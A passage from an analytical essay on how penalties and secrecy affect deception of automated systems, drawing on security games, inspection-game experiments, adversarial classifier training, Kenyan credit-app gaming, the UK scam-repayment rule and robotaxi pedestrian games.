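A defender can also reveal part of its schedule. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a police station that has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. It protects three districts. If an attack succeeds, the police lose 12, 12 or 2, depending on the district, and the attacker gains the same amount.

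If the police reveal how many patrols they have, their average loss is 6 on one-patrol days and 1.5 on two-patrol days. If they always show one patrol and put any second one in plain clothes, the attacker can't tell the days apart and keeps attacking the two valuable districts. The police still lose 6 on average on one-patrol days, but on two-patrol days they cover both districts and lose nothing. Secrecy reduces the average loss from 3.75 to 3.

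On two-patrol days, announcing the patrols becomes better than hiding them if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in the third district. Announcing both patrols lets the police steer the attacker there and gain 0.5 on average, while secrecy still gives them zero. Guo and colleagues prove that hiding patrols is never worse than announcing them when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, and they find that announcing becomes better once those interests are somewhat less opposed.

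Announcing a rate of checking looked better in the inspection game because it could deter the adversary from trying at all. The attacker in the police example always attacks somewhere, so an announcement cannot deter it. Similarly, a bank gains more from announcing its checks if thieves would give up in response than if they would just try a different payment channel. The bank could also announce how often it checks payments but hide how many analysts are on duty, which would make it harder for thieves to notice when the fraud team is overwhelmed.

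### Requirements to learn from incidents

The attacker produces part of the record that a regulator would want a deployer to learn from after a failure. A rule that made deployers move their checks to wherever recorded losses were greatest would force them into the same predictable behaviour that doubled the attacker's gain at the terminals. Similarly, an enemy could use one kind of decoy conspicuously, wait for the army to retrain its targeting software against it, and then switch to another.

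Ignoring incidents can also hurt the defender. If the attacker really has no interest in Terminal 2, a defender who learns this can guard Terminal 1 all the time and lose nothing, while one who keeps to the two-thirds schedule still loses 3.33 per attack. One possible compromise, based on the remedy from Gan and colleagues, is a rule requiring deployers to decide in advance how incidents will change their checks and to test that policy against attackers who fake their aims.

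The attacker's incentive to deceive also depends on how quickly the deployer must react. Under the flat fine, pretending to value the terminals equally earns the attacker an extra 1.67 on each later attack. If it must give up its whole gain on ten attacks to make the pretence convincing, it needs 20 later attacks to make up the loss. If the defender revises its schedule after only two incidents, it needs just four. A requirement to respond quickly to every incident therefore reduces what the attacker must give up to deceive the defender, although a slow response leaves a real weakness open for longer.

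## Experiments with people and with classifiers

In theory, how often people cheat in the inspection game depends only on the inspector's payoffs, and how often inspectors check depends only on the cheat's payoffs. In laboratory experiments, people paid to play the game have responded to the other side's payoffs, as the theory predicts, but also to their own.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

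The sociologist Heiko Rauhut began by testing the claim that heavier penalties for offenders reduce inspection but not crime (*Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 2009). The 196 participants, students at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they played 30 rounds with new partners each time.

A thief gained 5 points by taking money from another participant, who lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief and earned 10 if that person had stolen. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In the game's equilibrium, people steal half of the time under either penalty, and inspectors check 83% of the time when the penalty is 6 points and 20% of the time when it is 25.

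Rauhut and Junker appear to report results from the same group of people, so their paper is not independent confirmation. One set of sessions started with the light penalty and the other with the heavy one. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Light penalty first | Heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft under the light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
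| Theft under the heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection under the light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection under the heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

In a preliminary analysis in *Crime and Punishment*, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the heavy penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. The theory predicted that theft would not change and inspection would fall by 63 points.

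Theft fell because the inspectors adjusted too little. If they check 55% of the time under the light penalty, a theft earns 1.7 points on average, and if they check 40% of the time under the heavy penalty, it loses 5. The thieves were therefore responding sensibly to inspectors who were too lax under the light penalty and too strict under the heavy one. Low stakes may have contributed, since a point was worth 10 cents to a thief but only 2 cents to an inspector, so an inspection cost 10 cents.

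Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from experience. When these players made no mistakes, average theft and inspection rates matched the equilibrium. Adding random errors to their estimates did not reproduce the laboratory results, but making the decision itself about half random did. This randomness pulls both rates towards 50%, so inspectors check too little when the equilibrium rate is high and too much when it is low. A bank's fraud team might make the same mistakes if it works from habit.

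### Stronger incentives for the inspector

A robustness requirement changes the inspector's incentives rather than the thief's. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) varied the inspector's incentives in an experiment where 200 people again played potential thieves and inspectors. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also increased inspection, which the theory predicts should stay the same.

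This is the best laboratory support for the claim that penalizing deployers for missed deceptions deters adversaries. It also suggests that the penalty may lead to more checking than the formula implies. In the derivation for the inspection game, a heavier penalty on the deployer increased checking only temporarily. Rauhut found in the 2009 data that people learn only slowly in this game, so a laboratory session may end before the extra checking does. But if the extra checking persists outside the laboratory, a bank facing a heavier penalty will keep delaying more honest customers than the equilibrium suggests.

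This kind of experiment differs from a robustness requirement in two ways. Rauhut's inspectors earn a reward for a catch instead of incurring a penalty for a miss, and people may treat a gain differently from an avoided loss. The basic game also has no extra charge for checking an innocent person, so it cannot test the prediction that penalizing wrongful rejection makes deception more common.

### Sanctions and rewards

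In theory, an inspector's power to punish should not reduce cheating, but a second laboratory also found that it reduced cheating. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, paired 178 people at the University of Nottingham as employers and employees for at least 70 rounds. The employee chose whether to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect. An employee caught shirking lost that round's wage.

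In some versions, the employer could then spend up to 5 points to sanction or reward the employee, who lost or gained three times that amount. A selfish employer playing a single round would spend nothing, so every version has the same one-round equilibrium, with 75% inspection and 75% shirking.

| What the employer could add | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Sanctions, but only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
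| Rewards, but only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even with no sanctions or rewards, employees shirked much less than predicted. But the same two people met in every round, and repeated play has other equilibria with less shirking, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the theory. Rauhut's Leipzig experiment is a cleaner test of the formula because he changed the partners each round.

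Sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat. When sanctions required an inspection, employees who were caught shirking did it again in the next round 48% of the time if they received the maximum sanction and 50% of the time if they received none.

Rewards worked best when the employer could give them without paying for an inspection. They suit a deployer that has a continuing relationship with the people it screens. For example, a lender could offer better terms to borrowers whose figures have proved accurate. A bank has no comparable reward for a card thief, who will move on to another bank.

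### Visible penalties and hidden checks

Participants in the Leipzig and Nottingham games could learn from round to round how often inspectors checked. A fraudster may be able to read about a new penalty in the newspaper but not see directly how many payments a bank checks. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) studied what people infer in that position.

In one experiment, 675 people were put into groups of three, and each group was given 1,500 points for the German Red Cross. One person could take the points. Another chose the chance of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, and paid more for a higher chance. Monitoring earned this person nothing, so anyone who chose more than the minimum had another motive, such as protecting the donation. The potential taker knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, and could earn money by guessing that chance correctly.

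Monitors tended to choose a higher chance of detection at higher penalties when a participant had chosen the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Across all groups, only 34% of potential takers expected more monitoring at higher penalties, while 33% expected less and the rest expected no change or showed no pattern. On average, their estimates barely changed with the penalty. They still took the money less often when the penalty was higher, because the penalty itself deterred them.

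The penalty in this experiment fell on the taker. A fine on a bank gives a thief no direct reason to hold back, so it can deter the thief only by changing what they expect the bank to do. The experiment suggests that many people would not work out how the fine changes the bank's behavior. Deterrence might then depend on the bank publishing how often it checks, or on thieves finding out by getting caught.

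Career fraudsters would probably learn faster than these participants, who played once and saw the outcome only at the end. There is also little evidence about monitors at the highest penalty, because participants deliberately chose it in only four of 151 groups.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People may also feel freer to cheat a machine than a person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from a 2021 study by Karpus and others. Each participant played one round of a game with either a person or an AI agent for small sums of money.

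In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share the gains, so that each gets 70, or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting if the other cooperates.

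| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, second player in the trust game | 66% | 56% |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |

An expectation that the machine would cheat does not explain the Americans' behavior. Second players in the trust game chose after learning that their partner had trusted them, and most still kept the money if the partner was an AI agent. Americans who exploited an AI agent reported an average guilt of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

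The second player exploits the AI agent without deceiving it, because the player sends no false signal and the agent makes no error about what it sees. The result also differs from the compliance paradox, which depends on the system's reliability. Karpus and colleagues had the AI agent cooperate exactly as often as the human players did, so Americans exploited it more because it was a machine, not because it was more dependable. This willingness to exploit machines could be a separate reason for people to deceive AI systems, and a penalty on the deployer would not remove it.

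The result may not hold everywhere. The ten-point gap among second players in Japan was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The difference between the two countries was clear in the trust game but not statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma. All the participants were online volunteers playing for a bonus of about two dollars at most, so the results are weak evidence of how soldiers or professional thieves would behave.

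### Paying people to fool a phone app in Kenya

A field experiment in Kenya tested something closer to the deception of an AI system. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. It imitated apps that grant small loans based on calls and messages. Users of those apps have learned which habits raise their credit limits. In one message, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. In others, they offered money for appearing to have other traits, such as intelligence.

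To find out how hard each habit was to change, the researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to alter particular behaviours, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts in a given week. Participants changed their outgoing communications more easily than their incoming ones, and changed their texts, which are cheap, more easily than their calls. The variability of their call lengths was harder to change than the average length.

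A manipulation-aware algorithm uses these costs when it sets its weights. Suppose changing a habit by *m* units costs a person *km*²/2, and the algorithm pays *β*, its weight on that habit, for each unit. The person does best by changing the habit by *β*/*k* units. If *k* is 1 for sending texts and 4 for receiving calls, the same weight shifts texts four times as far as calls. A standard algorithm picks the weights that best fit how people behaved before anyone paid them, whereas the manipulation-aware one picks those that should predict best after people have responded, so it tends to rely less on habits that are easy to change. This applies the idea from strategic classification of giving less weight to evidence that people can fake.

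The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the algorithm. Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard algorithms by 23% on average, but that of the manipulation-aware algorithm by only about 8%. Anticipating manipulation thus prevented roughly two-thirds of the loss of accuracy from disclosure. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which the researchers have since revised, most recently as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

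A lender might instead keep its rule secret and retrain it whenever people learn to game it. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated retraining could perform poorly and stabilize slowly or not at all.

The researchers had openly invited participants in Kenya to play a part, so the participants were not hostile. The accuracy figures measure how much the manipulation damaged the predictions, not how many people tried it. The manipulation-aware algorithm may have done better because people tried less hard to fool it, or because their efforts affected it less.

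Björkegren and colleagues also cite two cases in which people appear to have misled real programmes. In one study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to understate their ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for social programme eligibility, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Both cases suggest that people respond quickly once they know which facts programmes use.

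### Training a classifier for likely aims

The designers of the Kenyan algorithm could anticipate manipulation because they knew what participants wanted. Most work on robust image classifiers instead assumes that the opponent wants to cause any error. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much this assumption hurts a classifier's performance.

The classifier experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The opponent can make a small change to every pixel of an image and knows the classifier well enough to calculate which change works best. In adversarial training, the usual defence, the designer makes such changes to the training images and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly. These changes can push an image towards any of the nine wrong labels.

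With ordinary training, the classifier labelled 93.1% of unaltered images correctly but mislabelled nearly every image that a fully hostile opponent had altered. Adversarial training raised accuracy against that opponent to 45.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.8%.

Real opponents usually want to cause more specific errors. Someone tampering with road signs may gain from making a classifier read "stop" as "yield" but not from most other mistakes. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore tested the adversarially trained classifier against opponents with a single target for each class, such as making every dog look like a truck. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the targets. Against opponents with three targets per class, it averaged 58.5%. Adversarial training had reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images to prevent errors that these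 opponents did not want.

Their alternative, strategic training, alters the training images only in ways that would benefit a plausible opponent. When the designer knew which single class the opponent wanted each class to be mistaken for, strategic training raised accuracy against that opponent by at least 6 points on average, and by up to 10 points when the targets were hard to reach. Making a classifier mistake a dog for a truck is harder than making it mistake a dog for a cat, so an opponent who needs the "truck" label is easier to stop.

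A designer may know only the general kind of error an opponent wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a classifier against opponents who gain only by making an animal look like a vehicle or the reverse, and the table shows the results.

| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent who wants animal–vehicle errors | Opponent who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against every error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
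| Against animal–vehicle errors | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

A regulator that ranked these classifiers by how well they withstand the most hostile opponent would choose the one trained against every error. An opponent who wanted animal–vehicle errors would then face a weaker defence, since that classifier gets about 33% of the images wrong instead of 27%. It would also make more mistakes on ordinary images. A requirement to resist every possible attack can therefore help an adversary who wants one particular kind of error.

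The last column shows the risk of training for likely aims. If the guess is wrong and the opponent will accept any error, accuracy is 33.4% instead of 45.5%. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how often opponents attack. If all mistakes are equally bad, the classifier trained against animal–vehicle errors makes fewer mistakes overall, even when the guess is wrong, as long as opponents alter fewer than about 30% of images. If a mistake on an altered image is five times as bad as one on an unaltered image, this threshold falls to about 8%.

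Those limits treat the rate of attack as fixed, which is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy that Tsebelis warned about. By the same calculation, ordinary training makes fewer mistakes than training against every error when opponents alter less than about 23% of images. But a classifier that fails on almost every altered image gives opponents a strong reason to alter more of them.

Designers can hedge by training mostly against the likely aim and sometimes against others. Hedging reduced both the damage from a wrong guess and the gain from a right one. When the opponent could want each class mistaken for any one other class, even training equally against all such opponents protected less in the worst case than training against every error. Hedging worked better when the designer guessed the wrong target but the right kind of error: against opponents who all wanted animal–vehicle errors, a heavily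 hedged classifier did slightly better than the one trained against every error.

How much a wrong guess about the opponent hurts accuracy also depends on the task. For errors within a category, such as mistaking a dog for a cat, strategic training gained only 3 points on CIFAR-10 against the intended opponents and lost about 5 against a fully hostile one. On a set of German road signs, the same type of classifier, trained against confusion between similar signs, scored 61.7% against a fully hostile opponent, while the classifier trained against every error scored 53.9%. Here the narrower training was better even against an opponent it was not designed for.

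The opponents in these tests attack every image, lose nothing by trying and never change their aims. The results therefore show how often deception succeeds, but not whether a better defence would lead anyone to give up. Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that designers could infer an opponent's aims from past attacks. Designers who did so would face the problem that Gan and colleagues found in security games, where an attacker gains by pretending to have different aims.

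### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varied a legal robustness requirement and measured how often people then deceived an AI system. The Kenyan study came closest, because it varied what people knew about an algorithm and measured how well the algorithm then performed. But disclosure corresponds to a transparency rule rather than a robustness requirement, and no one penalized the algorithm's owner for its mistakes.

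A laboratory experiment could fill part of the gap by adapting Rauhut's design. Some participants would submit genuine or forged documents, and others, the operators, would run a classifier and decide which documents to verify. The experimenter would vary the operators' penalties for accepting a forgery and for delaying a genuine document. If the inspection game is right, forgeries should become rarer as the penalty for accepting them rises, and more common as the penalty for delaying genuine documents rises. Another group could earn money whenever an operator paid a penalty, which would test whether the penalty itself attracts deception.

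## Banks that must repay scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks to repay most customers whom criminals trick into sending money. The rule raised the cost of failing to stop a scam for many banks. Because these banks face professional thieves, it is the closest real-world test of a penalty for being fooled. The test is inexact because the criminal deceives the customer first, and the bank's error is to release the payment or to provide the account that receives it.

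Banks call these scams authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer authorises the transfer. A victim might pay for a car that doesn't exist or move savings to a "safe account" after a call from someone posing as the bank.

### The terms of the rule

The main evidence on the rule is Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. According to the evaluation, a bank must repay up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The sending bank has five business days to pay. It can pause this period to gather information, but must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day.

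A bank can refuse to repay a customer who, through gross negligence, ignored a clear warning, reported the scam late, withheld information or would not involve the police. It can't apply this exception, or the excess, to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. Customers must claim within 13 months of their last payment to the scammer.

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. The Bank of England applies similar terms to CHAPS, which handles large transfers. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between accounts at the same bank.

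The Payment Systems Regulator first set the limit on repayments at £415,000 and cut it after the industry objected, according to the trade news site The Paypers. The regulator argued that a lower limit would probably reduce the risk of moral hazard, where customers take less care because someone else bears the loss (Payment Systems Regulator, 2024). The lower limit affects few people, since more than 99% of eligible claims fall below it.

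### Who gained a reason to stop scams

Before the new rule, many banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code that began in May 2019 and covered about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. These banks repaid 64% of losses on average, and other firms repaid 16%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing. The table applies these averages to a £1,000 scam and assumes that the new rule leads to full repayment.

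| Who pays | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that had joined the code | £640 | £500 |
| Sending bank outside the code | £160 | £500 |
| Receiving bank | £0 | £500 |

In the inspection game, deception becomes rarer when the deployer loses more from each deception it misses. The repayment rule sharply raised this loss for receiving banks, which can look for "mule" accounts that pass on stolen money, and also raised it for sending banks outside the code. A sending bank in the code might now lose less from each scam than before, so the rule could weaken its incentive to stop outgoing payments.

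Thieves still keep most of what they steal, since sending banks recovered only 16% of the eligible money after the rule began.

Customers can also exploit the rule by pretending to be victims. Someone could send £1,000 to an accomplice, report a scam and collect at least £900 from the bank. Because the false claimant receives the money the bank pays out, a more generous repayment rule attracts more false claims unless banks can detect them.

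### Scams fell on one measure and rose on another

Frontier Economics compared scams from April to December 2023, before the regulator published its final policy, with scams in the rule's first year. After seasonal adjustment, the value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025 as low-value purchase scams spread.

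UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows the opposite trend. Losses rose from £459.7 million in 2023 to £484.0 million in 2024 and £576.4 million in 2025. There were about 232,000 cases in both 2023 and 2024, and 248,070 in 2025.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources date a scam. Frontier Economics counts it when the customer pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, which means many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. UK Finance also counts scams against larger businesses and payments sent abroad.

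Frontier Economics counted losses by date of payment and, to compare the two periods fairly, included only those that victims reported within six months. This left out about a fifth of losses by value. If thieves switched to scams that victims take longer to report, this measure would fall even if total losses did not. UK Finance (2026) objected that the method undercounts romance and investment scams.

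Without investment scams, UK Finance's totals are £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025. On this measure, losses didn't fall between 2023 and 2025, although the totals still include payments outside the rule and some late claims.

The 2024 baseline has changed since it was first published. *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, from the consumer group Which?, gives UK Finance's original figures of just over £450 million lost and 20% fewer cases than in 2023. UK Finance's later report shows higher losses for 2024 and almost no fall in cases.

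According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), customers made about 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months. Of these, 301,500 were eligible, and banks repaid £316 million, or 88% of the eligible losses. In the evaluation's data, banks' repayments rose from 54% to 65% of all confirmed scam losses, including some that the rule doesn't cover. The total amount repaid hardly changed, because losses fell.

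### Did the rule cause the fall?

The Payment Systems Regulator attributes the fall to the rule. Frontier Economics concludes more cautiously that the rule caused at least part of it. Every bank came under the rule at the same time, so there were no banks outside it to compare them with.

The evaluation relies instead on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. Outgoing scams showed a similar pattern.

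This is what we would expect if the rule worked, because the firms with the most fraud stood to lose the most. But some firms may have had an unusually bad year in 2023 and would have improved anyway. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the original gap, since the worst firms received scams at 25 to 40 times the rate of the best. Some of the improvement could also have come from firms with weak controls copying the others.

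Interviews give more direct evidence of motive. One firm outside the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new defences, which included machine-learning models and a way to hold risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Banks in the code more often said the rule sped up existing plans, especially for detecting mule accounts. The interviews are consistent with the change in incentives, but they can't show how much fraud the rule prevented.

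Other changes helped banks stop scams. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule began, a new law gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. Regulators also extended Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer enters matches the account, from about 90% of transactions to 99% of Faster Payments. Both made checking easier, which also reduces deception in the inspection game, so they could have caused some of the fall.

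It is also unclear when the rule began to affect losses. The regulator published its final policy in December 2023, ten months before the rule took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports losses of £145 million in the first half of 2024, already down 18%. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, or losses may have been falling for other reasons.

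Unauthorised fraud is a useful comparison because banks already had to refund it. Its total barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025, so a general decline in fraud is a less likely explanation for the fall in APP scams. The comparison is rough, though, because thieves who gave up on APP scams may have moved to unauthorised fraud.

### The lies that banks find harder to check

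Thieves may also have changed the kind of lie they tell. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment from someone the customer meant to pay, such as a builder or a solicitor, from scams in which the customer pays the intended person but that person is a fraud. Adding up its figures by type gives these losses:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to a criminal | £241m | £198m | £160m | £139m |
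| Intended recipient is a criminal | £245m | £262m | £324m | £437m |

A name check can catch a redirected payment, but it can't show that a genuine account holder is selling a fake investment. UK Finance adds that victims who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings, and that these scams often start with small payments that look normal. In inspection game terms, the bank's check misses more of these deceptions, so a penalty on the bank does less to deter them.

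The table doesn't show a sharp effect from the rule. Losses to redirected payments fell by 18% in 2023, 19% in 2024 and 13% in 2025, so the decline began before the rule and didn't speed up afterwards. Late reporting could hide a change, particularly in investment scams.

Better checks can still stop particular lies from working. One bank added a sign to its app that shows whether the bank is really calling the customer, and introduced new rules for detecting scammers who impersonate the bank. Reports of these scams fell by more than 70%. The sign barely inconveniences honest customers, whereas persuading a victim of a romance scam to stop sending money can take several phone calls, some lasting hours.

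### Scams outside the rule

Some scams that the rule doesn't cover have grown, as the patrol models would predict. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses on scam payments to foreign accounts stayed fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of this £39 million increase, the increase would offset just over half of the estimated £73 million fall. These figures cover British customers who sent money abroad, so they don't show whether gangs turned to victims in other countries.

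Scams between accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though losses grew much less. Which? highlighted this increase and a rise in international scams. The timing is consistent with scammers shifting to these payments, but we can't determine the rule's effect from the increase alone, because a bank that improves its checks on domestic transfers may also stop more payments abroad.

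The evidence is weaker for cryptocurrency. Estimated losses on payments to exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were growing before the regulator finalized the rule and fell slightly after it took effect. Many banks also count these scams in their ordinary APP figures, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

Card fraud rose from 2.69 million cases in 2023 to 3.41 million in 2024 and 3.78 million in 2025. About two-thirds of that increase came in 2024, when the rule was in force for less than three months. Card losses rose from £551 million to £595 million over the two years, while remote banking losses fell from £152 million to £104 million.

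Most people who work against fraud believe that thieves move elsewhere when banks tighten controls. Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025), whose work the evaluation cites, studied 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums and found more discussion of how to get around anti-fraud technology after banks introduced it. The finding supports the claim that fraudsters adapt, but doesn't measure how many moved because of the British rule.

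### False victims

A survey of 18 payment firms found that suspected false claims rose from an average of 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 afterwards. Their total value rose less, from £2.4 million to £2.8 million a quarter, so the average suspected claim fell from about £1,600 to £1,100. Medium and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase. Those firms had repaid few victims before the rule, so the rule made false claims against them much more likely to succeed.

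Confirmed false claims make up only 0.2% of claims by number and 0.5% by value. The true share could be higher, because a bank may suspect a lie without having enough evidence to refuse payment. One firm told the evaluators that a first false claim was highly likely to succeed under the tight deadlines. Consumer groups replied that a bank with real suspicions can pause the deadline and investigate.

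The deadline limits how thoroughly banks can check claims. A longer investigation might expose more false claims, but it would also make real victims wait, and stricter decisions would deny some of them repayment. There is evidence of a small rise in suspected false claims at some firms, but not that false claims account for much of the money repaid.

### Careless customers

Some banks believe that customers have stopped checking sellers because the bank will refund them. If so, the effect should appear first in cheap purchases. Purchase-scam payments did rise by more than 10% after the rule, but purchase-scam cases had already been increasing for years, from 84,292 in 2020 to 156,516 in 2023, according to UK Finance.

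In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the repayment rule, so few customers could have been responding to it. Only about half of victims tried to get their money back. But repayment may change people's expectations. Among people whom a bank had already reimbursed, 53% felt confident of getting their money back again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers became less careful after the rule requiring banks to repay scam victims took effect. The share of claims from repeat claimants has risen, but the rise began before the rule and didn't speed up after it. Banks reject only about 3% of claims for lack of care by the customer, though there is no earlier figure to compare this with and some banks find the standard of care hard to apply.

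A better test would compare banks that waive the optional £100 excess with banks that deduct it in full. A customer who loses £60 may get everything back from a bank that waives the excess, but gets nothing back from one that deducts the full £100. If refunds make people careless, purchase scams below £100 should have grown faster at banks that waive the excess.

### Genuine payments that banks delay

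The rule doesn't make banks pay for delaying a legitimate payment, so they have a reason to hold more payments, and they report doing so. One firm outside the code said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Other firms described extra questions, warnings and account freezes. One consumer organisation described a customer with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and suffered from delays and freezes on her account.

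Nobody can yet say how many of these were wrongful rejections. The firms gave the evaluators no comparable figures on how often they hold payments, how many held payments are genuine, or how long customers wait. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays, but people may not complain about short delays. One firm said it held more payments after the rule but later stopped fewer genuine ones.

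Another firm increased its weekly alerts by 207%, and the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%. The value prevented per alert therefore fell by only about 5%, so the extra alerts were nearly as productive as the old ones. The figures don't show how many honest customers received an alert.

The missing data could change whether the rule looks worthwhile. Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, based on a £73 million fall in fraud and £44 million to £56 million in extra costs to payment firms. If each wrongful delay costs an honest customer £5 in time and trouble, between 3.4 million and 5.8 million delays a year would cancel that benefit. If the whole rise in international scams is attributed to the rule, and late-reported scams fell as much as the others, the estimate changes to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. But scams might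 have increased without the rule, in which case these estimates understate its benefit.

### Other ways to assign the loss

In June 2026 Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that Britain was still the only country to mandate repayment for APP fraud. The EU's Payment Services Regulation, provisionally agreed in November 2025, is narrower. It would make a bank refund customers who fall for someone impersonating that bank, and an online platform could have to compensate the bank if the platform knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorise, so it excludes most of the scams that Britain covers. The bank pays if it neglected a listed duty, a telecoms company pays if only it was at fault, and otherwise the customer bears the loss. Australia's Parliament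 passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Once the government designates their sectors, banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms must take reasonable steps against scams, and those that fail face fines and may have to pay compensation. Under the Singaporean and Australian designs, someone who falsely claims to be a victim has less to gain from a bank that meets its duties, but such a bank also has less reason to look for scams that those duties don't cover.

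## Robotaxis that must stop for people and obstacles

A driverless taxi has to decide almost at once whether to brake, whereas a bank can hold a suspicious payment while it investigates. The operator could lose its permit if the car hits someone, so designers make the car stop for people and for most objects in its path. Anyone who wants to delay the car can exploit this, often without deceiving it. For example, they can stand in front of the car, which involves no deception for a check to detect.

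### A game of chicken at the crossing

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way to cars, even where they have priority, because they have more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car has no such driver, and it obeys the law. A pedestrian who knows this can step out and make the car stop every time, provided it has room to brake.

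The economics blog post *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019) gives illustrative payoffs for such a game. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian gains 3 by stepping out and nothing by waiting. If the car keeps going with probability *q*, the pedestrian gains 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q* on average by stepping out and *q* by waiting, so stepping out is better only when *q* is below one in three. A loss of 5 understates the harm of a serious injury. With a loss of 5,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,700, so a few careless drivers are enough to keep people on the pavement.

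With the payoffs above, the car does better to keep going as long as fewer than 43% of pedestrians step out. If a penalty on the operator raises the car's loss from a collision from 3 to 30, that limit falls to 9%. Above the limit, cars do better to stop, which makes stepping out more attractive, so more people do it. The two sides' reactions reinforce each other here, whereas in the inspection game they produce a cycle. The penalty therefore makes it easier to reach the outcome where pedestrians step out and cars stop. A rule that cars must always stop leads to that outcome immediately.

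The argument depends on pedestrians being able to recognise an automated car. The Drive notes that people who can't tell who is driving may wait. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a sensor may fail to detect the pedestrian, which is another reason for caution.

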